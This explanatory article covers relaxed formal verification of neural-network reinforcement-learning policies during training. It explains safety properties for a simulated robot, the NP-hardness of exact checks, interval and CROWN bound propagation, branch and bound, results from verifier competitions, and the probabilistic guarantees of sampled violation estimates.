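# Relaxed formal verification inside reinforcement learning: checking safety properties during training

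## What is a safety check on a learned policy, and why is an exact one too slow for training?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Some researchers now combine the two by checking an agent against written safety rules during training and using the results to steer its learning. A full proof takes too long to repeat thousands of times in one training run, so they use relaxed verification, which means any check that gives up part of what a full proof offers in exchange for speed.

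Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that formal methods can in principle apply to a neural network because, although nobody writes it line by line, it still carries out a precise sequence of arithmetic steps. Specifying what the network should do is often harder. Nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Rules for machines that move are easier to write. For example, an engineer can express in numbers the rule that a robot should not drive forward into a wall.

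### How the agent learns

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) simulated a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot3, in arenas four metres square. At each time step the agent receives the state, which describes its situation in thirteen numbers: eleven laser readings of the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, plus the distance and heading of a goal. The agent then takes one of a fixed list of actions, each a combination of forward speed and turning speed. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward, which is 1 if the robot reaches the goal. Otherwise the reward is how much closer the robot has moved to the goal since the previous step, minus a small constant that lowers the total reward for long routes. An episode lasts at most 500 steps.

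The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes, and here it is a neural network. In the simplest set-up the network outputs one score per action and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Training aims to maximise the expected total reward,

J(π) = E( Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ),

where π is the policy, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent acts for a while, the training algorithm works out which small change to the network's weights would have raised the total, makes that change, and starts again. A training run repeats this cycle many times. Each update produces a slightly different function, and a proof about the network before an update does not cover the network after it.

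### Costs, and why they need crashes

The reward described above does not penalize collisions. In some arenas the lasers register obstacles that the robot can drive through, so a policy trained only to maximize reward has an incentive to cut across them. Safe reinforcement learning usually addresses this with a second signal, the cost, which is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise.

A training algorithm can use the cost as a penalty, subtracting it from the reward, so that unsafe behaviour simply pays less. Or it can set a limit d on the expected total cost J_C(π) and look for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay under it:

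maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

In practice, many algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty by subtracting λ · (J_C(π) − d) from the objective. During training, they raise the weight λ while the cost is over the limit and lower it towards zero once the cost is under it. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, points out two weaknesses. A very low limit can produce a policy that fails at its task, and the cost is an average over the experience the agent collected, so staying under the limit does not prove that the policy is safe in situations the agent did not meet.

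Marchesini and colleagues also object that the cost signal applies only to the state and action that produced it. Suppose the robot hits a wall while its front laser reads 0.03 and the goal lies to the left. The resulting cost of 1 gives no information about driving forward with the goal to the right, or with a front reading of 0.04, although any engineer could say that those are just as bad. Constrained algorithms typically train another function to predict future cost from each state, and that function needs many examples of cost before it predicts well. The agent therefore has to crash many times to learn not to crash, which is a drawback when the aim is to have few unsafe events. Neural networks do generalise between similar states, so the agent does not need to crash in every one.

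### A rule in numbers

The engineer's knowledge can enter as a safety property, a rule of the form "for every input in this region, the output must not be that action". The region is the precondition region. For the robot, Marchesini and colleagues wrote the rule "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward" as follows:

- the front laser reading x₅ lies between 0 and 0.05;
- the other ten laser readings lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their full range;
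- the goal's distance and heading lie anywhere between −1 and 1, again the full range;
- under these conditions, the chosen action must not be number 4, forward.

The figure of 0.05 is the smallest normalised distance at which measurements showed that the robot, turning at top speed, can still avoid an obstacle in front of it. Two similar rules forbid turning left when an obstacle is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right.

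The last line of the rule is really a condition on scores. Write y_k for the score of the forbidden action. The policy respects the rule at a given input if at least one other action scores higher than y_k. If forward scores 3 and two turning actions score 1 and 2, the policy drives forward and breaks the rule. (Marchesini and colleagues print a stricter inequality, under which the forbidden action must score below all the others, but their algorithm counts a violation only when the forbidden action comes out on top.)

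A rule of this kind covers only one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can pass the check at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

### Asking whether, and asking how much

The decision problem is to determine whether a policy violates a safety property on any input in the precondition region. The counting problem is to determine how large the violating part of the region is. Its size as a fraction of the region is called the violation value.

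A yes/no check is a poor training signal. The robot's rules cover an enormous variety of situations, and Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli observed in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that policies rarely respect such broad rules everywhere. A yes/no check would therefore return "broken" for nearly every version of the network, whether the fault covered four fifths of the region or a thousandth of it. A violation value, by contrast, can fall as the policy improves.

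The violation value weights all inputs in the region equally, but a running robot meets some of them far more often than others, so the value does not measure the chance of an accident. There is some evidence that it still tracks danger, though it comes from a small sample of six hand-picked networks. Corsi and colleagues took six networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which total reward could not distinguish because all had the maximum, and compared their violation values on two simple rules with their error rates on a separate set of safety-critical encounters. The network with a violation value of about 50% had an estimated collision rate of 14.21%, and the one at about 5% had a rate of 0.72%, with the other four in order between them.

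A check is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always proves a true property, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "not proved" is sound but useless. A program that tries a thousand random inputs and declares the property proved if they all pass is complete, since a true property always passes, but it is unsound because it may miss a bad input. Exact verification is both sound and complete, and it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, which is an actual input at which the policy takes the forbidden action.

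### Why exactness is expensive

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit is either on or off for a given input. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check over a box of inputs. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so a network with 64 units can have up to about 18 billion billion. Exact verifiers skip most of these patterns, but no known method skips enough of them to be fast on every network.

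The decision problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" once it has an example. Here the example is an unsafe input, and running the network on it once confirms the violation. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast general method for one would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one. The original result comes from *Reluplex* (2017), which also introduced an early exact verifier and tested it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

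A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a feel for where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of m clauses, each a list of three conditions of which at least one must hold. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. Soltanalian gives each variable an input between 0 and 1 and each clause four ReLU units, with weights chosen so that the largest output the network can produce is exactly

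(m − u) / 3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. With 30 clauses, the output can reach 10 if the formula has a solution and can get no higher than about 9.67 if it has none. A verifier that settles whether the output ever exceeds 9.8 has therefore solved the logic problem too.

Exact verification is hard even for small networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that one layer is enough for hardness, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows the same for networks with a single input and layers four units wide. Soltanalian's theorem addresses whether adding a little random noise to the weights would remove the hard cases. It shows that no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

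These theorems are about worst cases, and Soltanalian states that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Verifiers succeed on many real networks, and they keep getting better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition that compares them on speed and scale. But the theorems mean there is no guarantee of how long the next check will take. This matters more during training than afterward, because training has to wait for the result and the network changes with every update.

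The counting problem is harder still. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved it #P-complete for inputs on a finite grid. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a count also answers the yes/no question. Their exact method uses a yes/no verifier to check whether the region contains any unsafe input and then whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. On a toy network with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, it found 8,951 unsafe points among 10,201, a violation value of 87.7%. A grid with the same spacing over the robot's precondition region has more than 10²⁵ points. The method can settle large pieces without cutting them further, but the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs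 in thirteen dimensions can have many folds, and each fold requires more cuts.

### The measured gap

For exact checks, the robot study used ProVe, which Corsi and colleagues built in 2021. ProVe uses branch and bound, which means it splits a region into smaller pieces and computes a lower and an upper limit on every action's score in each piece. If the upper limit for "forward" lies below the lower limit for some other action, the policy never drives forward anywhere in that piece, and the piece is safe. If the limits overlap in a way that leaves it unclear whether the piece is safe or unsafe, ProVe splits the piece and checks again. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of rounds of splitting. To ensure that it finishes, ProVe stops splitting at a minimum size, which for the robot was the precision of the laser sensor, so "exact" here means exact down to that precision.

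ProVe was fast by the standards of 2021. Because the pieces are independent, a graphics card can process many of them at once. On fifteen standard aircraft properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, while Neurify, an earlier verifier, took 25,527. ProVe's developers suggested that this speed could make it possible to compute such limits inside the training loop.

Two of them, Marchesini and Farinelli, also co-wrote the 2023 robot study, which tested that hope. The study took ten policies saved at random moments of training and measured their violation values on the three rules. ProVe took about 157 seconds on average. The alternative was a sampled check, which estimates the violation value by drawing 10,000 random inputs from the precondition region, running the network on all of them, and counting how often it picks the forbidden action. That took about 0.06 seconds, and the average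 was within one percentage point of ProVe's 76.53%. Drawing only 100 inputs still took 0.053 seconds, because the hardware handles the whole batch together.

Now suppose a training run includes 10,000 checks.

| Method | One check | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| ProVe | about 157 seconds | about 18 days |
| Sampled check, 10,000 inputs | about 0.06 seconds | about 10 minutes |

An agent that triggered one check at every step would reach ten thousand checks in only twenty full-length episodes. Researchers also repeat each experiment from different random starting points, ten times in this study, which would turn 18 days of computing into half a year for a single algorithm.

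Both timings are for the counting problem. The decision problem would have been trivial on policies this bad, because about three in four random inputs break the rule and one such input is enough to prove that a policy is unsafe. It becomes difficult later, when training has removed most of the violations and the check has to distinguish very few violations from none.

The factor of roughly 2,600 also comes from one tool on one small network. A verifier a hundred times faster than ProVe would cut the 18 days to between four and five hours, which some laboratories might well accept. But the gap tends to widen again as the task gets harder. In a comparison reported in Marzari and colleagues' survey, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region of one aircraft collision-avoidance network, while approximate methods covered about 90% of that region in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds.

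### What a check can give up

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even estimating a network's worst output to within a fixed margin is NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer does not by itself make the check fast. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, a check that is always fast must sometimes be inconclusive or wrong, or else answer an easier question than the original one.

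The mildest way to speed up the check is to give up completeness. The verifier computes a range that is wider than the network's true output range but guaranteed to contain it. Its proofs are still valid, but it fails to prove some true properties because the range is too wide. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier takes exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one needs only polynomial time.

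Giving up soundness is more dangerous, because the check can then approve a policy that breaks the rule. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) did this deliberately in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, treating the highest and lowest outputs from a few sampled inputs as the true limits. In one test, the real range of outputs was 0.0091 wide. Sampling gave 0.0063, missing almost a third of the range, and the missing part could contain a violation. Neurify's guaranteed range, before any splitting, was 11 wide, which is more than a thousand times the real width and too wide to be useful.

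A check can also give a probabilistic guarantee, such as 99% confidence that the violation value is below some bound. The 1% chance of error is then an explicit part of the result, whereas an unsound check gives no such figure.

Other relaxations keep the proof method but apply it to a smaller or simpler problem. A verifier can check only a limited number of steps, such as a single decision or the next ten, and leave the rest of the episode unchecked. It can also check a stand-in, such as a simpler policy that imitates the neural network or a simplified model of how the world responds to each action. A proof about the stand-in can be exact, but whether it holds for the real robot depends on how closely the stand-in matches the network and the floor the robot drives on.

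## How can a verifier use loose bounds and still prove something?

A bound can be inaccurate and still support a proof, as long as the error only goes in one direction. To show that a policy never prefers "forward" to "turn left" in some region, a verifier only needs a lower bound on the "turn left" score minus the "forward" score. If that bound is positive, the rule holds, even if the exact difference is larger. Bound propagation computes such bounds by passing lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer.

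A very small network is enough to show how this works and where it fails. It has one input x, which lies anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(−x). The safe action's lead, meaning its score minus the score of the forbidden action, is

lead = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The two hidden units are never active at the same time, so their sum is the distance of x from zero. The lead is smallest at x = 1 and x = −1, where it equals 0.5. The policy is therefore safe on the whole region, and the question is whether a verifier can prove this with little computation.

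### Intervals

The cheapest method keeps one lower and one upper limit for every unit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each layer's limits as a centre c (the midpoint) and a radius r (half the width). A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

c′ = W·c + b and r′ = |W|·r,

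where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The new limits are c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its limits are simply relu(lower) and relu(upper).

In the small network, x has centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer multiplies it by 1 and by −1, and both results range over [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each range over [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The last layer gives the lead a centre of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its limits are −0.5 and 1.5.

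The lower limit is negative, so the bounds don't prove the property. A lead of −0.5 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it computes a range for each unit but doesn't track how the units depend on one another.

Part of this loss is easy to avoid. Suppose the safe action scores 2h + 1 and the forbidden one scores 2h, with h between 0 and 1. Separate limits for the two scores are [1, 3] and [0, 2], which overlap even though the safe action always scores exactly 1 higher. Gowal and colleagues subtract the scores inside the last layer's weights before computing any limits, so the 2h cancels. This does not reduce losses in earlier layers, where a ReLU separates the terms that should cancel.

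Interval bounds are loose but fast to compute. Calculating them takes about as much computation as running the network twice, however many inputs the region contains.

### Proved safe, proved violated, undecided

Write L for the computed lower limit on the lead and U for the upper one. The true range lies somewhere inside [L, U], which leaves three possible verdicts:

- if L is above zero, the policy obeys the rule at every input in the region;
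- if U is below zero, it breaks the rule at every input in the region;
- if zero lies between them, the calculation has settled nothing.

Safe and unsafe policies can both get an undecided verdict, so the verdict is not weak evidence of danger. If the constant in the small network changes from 1.5 to 0.8, the true minimum drops to −0.2, and the policy breaks the rule near both ends of the region. The interval bounds are [−1.2, 0.8], so the verdict is undecided, as it was for the safe version.

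Verifiers therefore usually also look for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs. At x = 1 the altered network has a lead of −0.2, which proves the violation without any bounds.

With more than two actions, even exact bounds on each action's lead can leave a region undecided. The robot obeys its rule near a wall if either turning action outscores "forward", but only the left turn may do so in one part of the region and only the right turn in another. Neither turn's lead over "forward" is then positive throughout the region, so the verifier has to check the parts separately.

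### Two lines around each ReLU

A better method keeps track of x itself. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which replaces every ReLU with two straight lines, one never above it and one never below it. Sums of straight lines are straight lines, so the calculation can carry x through to the output.

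Let z be the input to a ReLU, with known limits l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and both lines are simply z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and both lines are zero. Only a unit whose limits straddle zero, an unstable unit, needs an approximation:

a·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l),

where a can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u], and the lower line passes through the origin.

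In the small network both units are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are

relu(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The lead subtracts both units, so replacing them with something larger gives a valid lower bound:

lead ≥ 1.5 − (1 + x)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The x terms cancel, and the resulting bound proves the policy safe. Each line is inaccurate on its own, giving 0.5 at x = 0, where the ReLU is 0. But because both lines refer to the same x, their errors no longer add up at an impossible input.

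For a larger network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU it looks at the sign of the coefficient in front of the unit. For a lower bound, a unit with a negative coefficient gets its upper line and a unit with a positive coefficient gets its lower line. The procedure then multiplies by the previous layer's weights and repeats, until only the network's inputs remain:

lead ≥ w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + k.

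If each input xᵢ ranges over a centre cᵢ plus or minus rᵢ, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

Σ wᵢcᵢ + k − Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ,

which takes one line of arithmetic. A matching upper bound comes from swapping the lines. It can also expose a violation: in the version with the constant 0.8, using the lower lines relu(x) ≥ x and relu(−x) ≥ 0 gives lead ≤ 0.8 − x, which is negative for every x above 0.8.

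The lines depend on l and u for every hidden unit, so the verifier must finish a backward pass for each layer before starting the next. For m layers of n units, Zhang and colleagues give the total as O(m²n³) operations, which is far more than interval bounds need but still polynomial. In 2018, a network with over 10,000 units took about a minute on one processor core.

Zhang and colleagues set the free slope a to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. By choosing a this way and allowing the two lines to have different slopes, they could certify input disturbances up to 26% larger than an earlier method with parallel lines could.

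The smallest area does not always give the best final bound, though. On the same region, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so it never exceeds 1. With a = 0 the upper bound is 1, and with a = 1 it is 2, although both slopes leave the same area. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) also reports that tighter lines around individual units can loosen the final bound. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so it can stop at any time and the bound will still be sound.

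### Where the looseness comes from

CROWN happens to give the exact minimum for the small network, but it is looser on a slightly bigger one that Marzari works through in his thesis, with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. That network's true output range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and interval bounds give −56 to 32.

In Marzari's network, the error in the computed intervals grows with depth. The bounds going into the first pair of ReLUs are exact. At the second pair, one unit has a true range of 0 to 20 but a computed range of 0 to 32. At the output, the computed range is 70% wider than the true one. Each layer takes in ranges that are already too wide and multiplies their radii by |W|, which has no negative entries, so the contributions cannot cancel.

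A wider region also loosens the bounds, because it makes more units unstable and widens the gap at each one. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −l·u/(u − l). If the limits are −s and s, the gap is s/2, so doubling the range doubles the gap. When x ranges over [−s, s] in the small network, the interval bound on the lead is 1.5 − 2s, while the true minimum is 1.5 − s. Intervals can therefore prove safety only for s below 0.75, although the policy is safe for every s below 1.5.

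How loose the bounds are also depends on how a network's weights implement its function. Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition describes a test set from a program called ReluSplitter. The program rewrites a network to compute exactly the same outputs with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Over several time steps, the errors compound. Suppose a robot at position p moves by −p/2 at each step, so its distance from the origin halves. If p lies in [−1, 1], the move lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the robot is within 0.001 of the origin, but the computed interval is about [−58, 58]. Keeping p as a variable removes this error, since p − p/2 is p/2.

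Linear relaxation has a similar problem, because verifiers often enclose the reachable set in an upright box before they begin the next step. A square that turns by 45 degrees keeps its size, but the upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide. After ten such steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) encountered this problem in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* with a simulated vehicle that drives forward and turns. Under a simple linear policy, every sampled run avoided both obstacles, but the boxes computed with CROWN overlapped one of them, so they did not prove the policy safe. A verifier can instead treat all the steps as one long network and carry the starting state through all of it, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

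### Splitting the region

Branch and bound, the method behind ProVe, can resolve an undecided verdict by splitting the region. The small network's region, for example, can be split at x = 0. On the right-hand piece, x lies in [0, 1] and −x in [−1, 0], so h₂ is always 0. Intervals now give h₁ between 0 and 1 and a lead of at least 0.5. The left-hand piece is the mirror image, so the two calculations together prove the property that a single calculation over the whole region left undecided.

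The location of the cut matters. If the cut is at x = 0.5 instead, the left-hand piece still contains zero in its interior, so the intervals still allow both units to be on. The lower limit on that piece is exactly 0, so it needs another cut.

Splitting the inputs keeps every proof sound, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Halving each input of the thirteen-input robot once gives 8,192 pieces, and halving each again gives about 67 million. A verifier can instead split on a hidden unit, with one branch where the unit is on and one where it is off. This often works better in networks with many inputs, but k unstable units can still produce 2ᵏ branches. Once a branch has fixed every unit, a standard solver can settle the remaining linear formula, so the method is complete.

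Good verifiers avoid much of this work by choosing the cuts likely to bring the largest improvement. Older tools solved a separate optimisation problem for each piece, while newer ones, such as α,β-CROWN, build the on/off conditions into the bound propagation. Marzari credits this change with a large gain in speed.

Some properties still take too long to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test on six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994. On one of the networks, it failed to finish about one property in seven.

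### How current verifiers compare

For reinforcement learning policies, the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares several tools on small fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed list of actions. Many of the tools took similar times on a standard aircraft collision-avoidance property. The times differed more on policies for balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and rejoining an aircraft formation, where methods built on bound propagation beat exact solvers by a margin that grew with the number of properties. The survey singles out α,β-CROWN and the ModelVerification.jl toolbox, which Marzari's thesis presents as partly his own work. The properties in that comparison concern sensor noise around a given state, so their input regions are much smaller than the region for the robot's rule about walls, which leaves twelve of thirteen inputs free.

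Mapping the whole unsafe region is still slow for these policies, and would mean a long wait between policy updates. PREMAP, which combines bounds with splitting, needed 32 seconds to cover about 75% of the unsafe region for the pole-balancing policy, 85 seconds to cover a similar share in the landing task, and 656 seconds to cover 79% in the formation task.

In both 2025 and 2026, the best tools in the annual neural network verification competition combined linear bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams. The July 2026 competition had thirteen tools, and α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points. Vibecheck, a newcomer whose developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished close behind with 2,279.

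One entry, SuperSimple, helps to separate the effect of bounding from that of splitting, because it never splits. Konstantin Kaulen submitted it as a deliberately basic baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each.

| Test set | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 139 | 54 |
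| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 59 | 14 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 6 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN also had a graphics card and several other refinements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of region size, but the results are consistent with it. A single pass of bounds proved none of the safety certificates, which have to hold over an entire state space. Broad safety rules for a robot are probably closer to those certificates than to the malware classifiers. SuperSimple came closer to the winner at finding counterexamples, with 1,007 across the main track against the winner's 1,182.

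Exact checks have also become much faster on small networks. The aircraft benchmark has 186 properties of networks with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. When researchers first published it, some of the checks took days or never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN took around two seconds on many of them, not counting start-up. At that rate 10,000 checks would take between five and six hours, which is feasible, but each check returns only a yes or a no.

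Even when a verification method is sound on paper, the software that implements it can give wrong answers. The 2026 organisers recorded 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because a computed lower limit of 0.0000001 proves little if the arithmetic is less precise than that. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

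### Bounds as functions of the weights

Bound propagation uses multiplications, additions, absolute values and ReLUs. The network itself uses the same kinds of operation, so training software can differentiate the resulting bounds too. For each weight, it can compute how much the lower limit on the lead would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly.

Put an adjustable weight v into the small network, so that the hidden units are relu(v·x) and relu(−v·x), with v = 1 to begin with. For positive v, the interval bound is

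L = 1.5 − 2v,

and its derivative with respect to v is −2. Lowering v therefore raises the bound. A step from 1 to 0.6 moves L from −0.5 to 0.3, and an undecided region becomes a proved one. The verdict alone would have given no such guidance, since it is still "undecided" at v = 0.8.

The derivative is undefined at zero for ReLUs and absolute values, but ordinary training already works despite this. CROWN's rule for choosing the slope a can also make the bound jump when a unit's limits change slightly. Researchers still train with such bounds. Gowal and colleagues put interval bounds into the loss function of image classifiers, and Chaudhury and colleagues differentiate CROWN bounds through a policy and the motion of the vehicle it steers.

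A gradient of this kind improves the bound but does not necessarily improve the policy. At v = 1 the small network was already safe, with a true minimum lead of 0.5, and the linear relaxation could prove it, but training against the interval bound would still have changed the weight.

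## What does a check by random sampling guarantee?

Random sampling avoids the looseness of computed bounds because it runs the real network on real inputs and records the results. But it leaves almost every input untested, so the result comes with a probability instead of a proof. That probability refers to different things in different methods and is easy to misread.

The sampled check estimates the violation value, v. Marchesini and colleagues run it whenever the robot's current state falls inside the precondition region. They draw m inputs from the region, with every point equally likely, count the violations and divide by m. To detect a violation, the algorithm subtracts the forbidden action's score from every action's score. If the largest difference is zero, no other action scored higher, so the input counts as a violation. For example, if "forward" is forbidden and scores 3, while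 the turns score 1 and 2, the differences are 0, −2 and −1, which is a violation.

When the robot is in a corner and two rules apply at once, the algorithm draws m inputs for each rule and divides the total number of violations by 2m. A policy that breaks one rule on 20% of that rule's region and never breaks the other therefore gets a violation rate of about 10%.

The uncertainty is about how large the violating part is and, if the count is zero, whether there is one at all.

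### How many samples are enough

A random input from the region breaks the rule with probability exactly v. The count therefore behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The estimate v̂ (the count divided by m) is right on average, and its standard deviation is

√( v(1 − v) / m ),

which is never more than 1/(2√m). That is 5 percentage points for 100 samples and half a point for 10,000. The number of network inputs does not appear in the formula, so a policy with thirteen inputs needs no more samples than a policy with two. This is the main attraction of sampling over branch and bound, where extra inputs can multiply the number of pieces.

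A guarantee also has to limit the chance of an unusually large error. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attach probabilistic guarantees to the sampled violation value. The usual tools for this are concentration inequalities. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality gives

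P( |v̂ − v| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 99% confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, so 1,060 samples are enough.

A Chernoff bound leads to a larger number. It limits the error relative to v:

P( |v̂ − v| ≥ ηv ) ≤ 2·exp(−mvη²/3), for η between 0 and 1.

Putting ε in place of ηv turns the exponent into −mε²/(3v). Since v is unknown, the safe choice is to replace it with its largest possible value, 1, which gives

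m ≥ (3/ε²) · ln(2/δ),

or 6,358 samples for the same error and confidence. Both answers are valid, but the Chernoff version is six times as large because replacing v with 1 throws away its advantage, which is that it gets stronger when violations are rare. If an engineer somehow knew that v was at most 0.05, the original form would need only 318 samples. In practice the choice matters little for the robot, because extra samples cost almost no time.

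Before the samples are drawn, there is at least a 99% chance that the estimate will land within 0.05 of v, the policy's violation value. This chance comes from the random sampling, since v is fixed. Marzari describes v as a probability, which is correct only for an input drawn uniformly at random from the region.

### Covering a whole training run

One check in a hundred may miss by more than 0.05, so a run with 100,000 checks could contain about a thousand bad estimates. Dividing the permitted 1% chance of error equally among the checks gives 99% confidence that none of the estimates is bad. Each check then has δ = 0.0000001, and Hoeffding's inequality gives about 3,360 samples per check. This is only about three times as many as a single check needs at δ = 0.01, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

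The guarantee holds only if every check draws fresh samples, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the draws are independent of the policy under test. If a training program reuses one set of 3,360 inputs to save time, each update lowers the violations on those inputs, and after many updates the policy may obey the rule on all of them while still breaking it on others. With fresh draws, the guarantee holds even if the policy depends on every earlier sample, because it cannot depend on the new ones.

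### The comparison with ProVe

ProVe's mean violation value was 76.53%. The sampled check of Marchesini and colleagues gave 76.00% with 100 inputs, 76.13% with 1,000 and 76.17% with 10,000. The paper reports errors of 0.69% for 100 inputs and 0.47% for 10,000. These are relative errors, equivalent to gaps of 0.53 and 0.36 percentage points.

During training, the algorithm acts on single estimates, and an average over many estimates doesn't show how far off a single one can be. For a policy with a violation value near 76%, one estimate from 100 inputs is typically off by about four percentage points.

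The gap also shrinks less than it should as the sample grows. With 10,000 inputs, sampling error in the average over ten policies and three rules should be below 0.1 percentage points, but the gap is 0.36. All nine published averages (three rules at three sample sizes) also fall below ProVe's figure, so there is probably a small systematic difference between the two methods, possibly because of how ProVe treats the pieces still undecided when it stops splitting. A difference of this size hardly matters for policies that break the rule on three quarters of the region, but those policies are also the easiest to measure.

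### Rare failures

Suppose that training has gone well and only 0.1% of the region still violates the rule. The chance that 100 random inputs all miss it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

so nine checks out of ten return a violation value of zero. The estimate is well within 0.05 of the truth, as the guarantee promised. It just cannot distinguish a nearly safe policy from a safe one.

More samples help, but only in proportion. If m inputs produce no violation, the highest value of v that is still plausible at confidence 1 − δ solves (1 − v)ᵐ = δ, which gives

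v = 1 − δ^(1/m) ≈ ln(1/δ) / m.

With 10,000 clean samples and 99% confidence, the limit is about 0.046%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 1.5%, because it doesn't use the zero count. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 4.6 million clean samples, and no finite number of samples lowers it to zero.

A box that fills a small percentage of a region's volume can also cover much of each input's range. In a region with thirteen inputs, a box that fills 0.046% of the volume can span 55% of the range of every input, so an engineer looking at any one sensor would not consider it a corner case.

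### Sampled ranges inside linear relaxation

Sampling can also tighten computed bounds. CROWN's final bound is only as tight as the limits it uses for each hidden unit. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which instead sets those limits by running a large random sample through the network and recording the lowest and highest value at each hidden unit. It then carries out the linear relaxation as usual. On the two-input network from Marzari's thesis, whose true minimum output is −33, the method raises CROWN's lower bound from −42 to −34.4.

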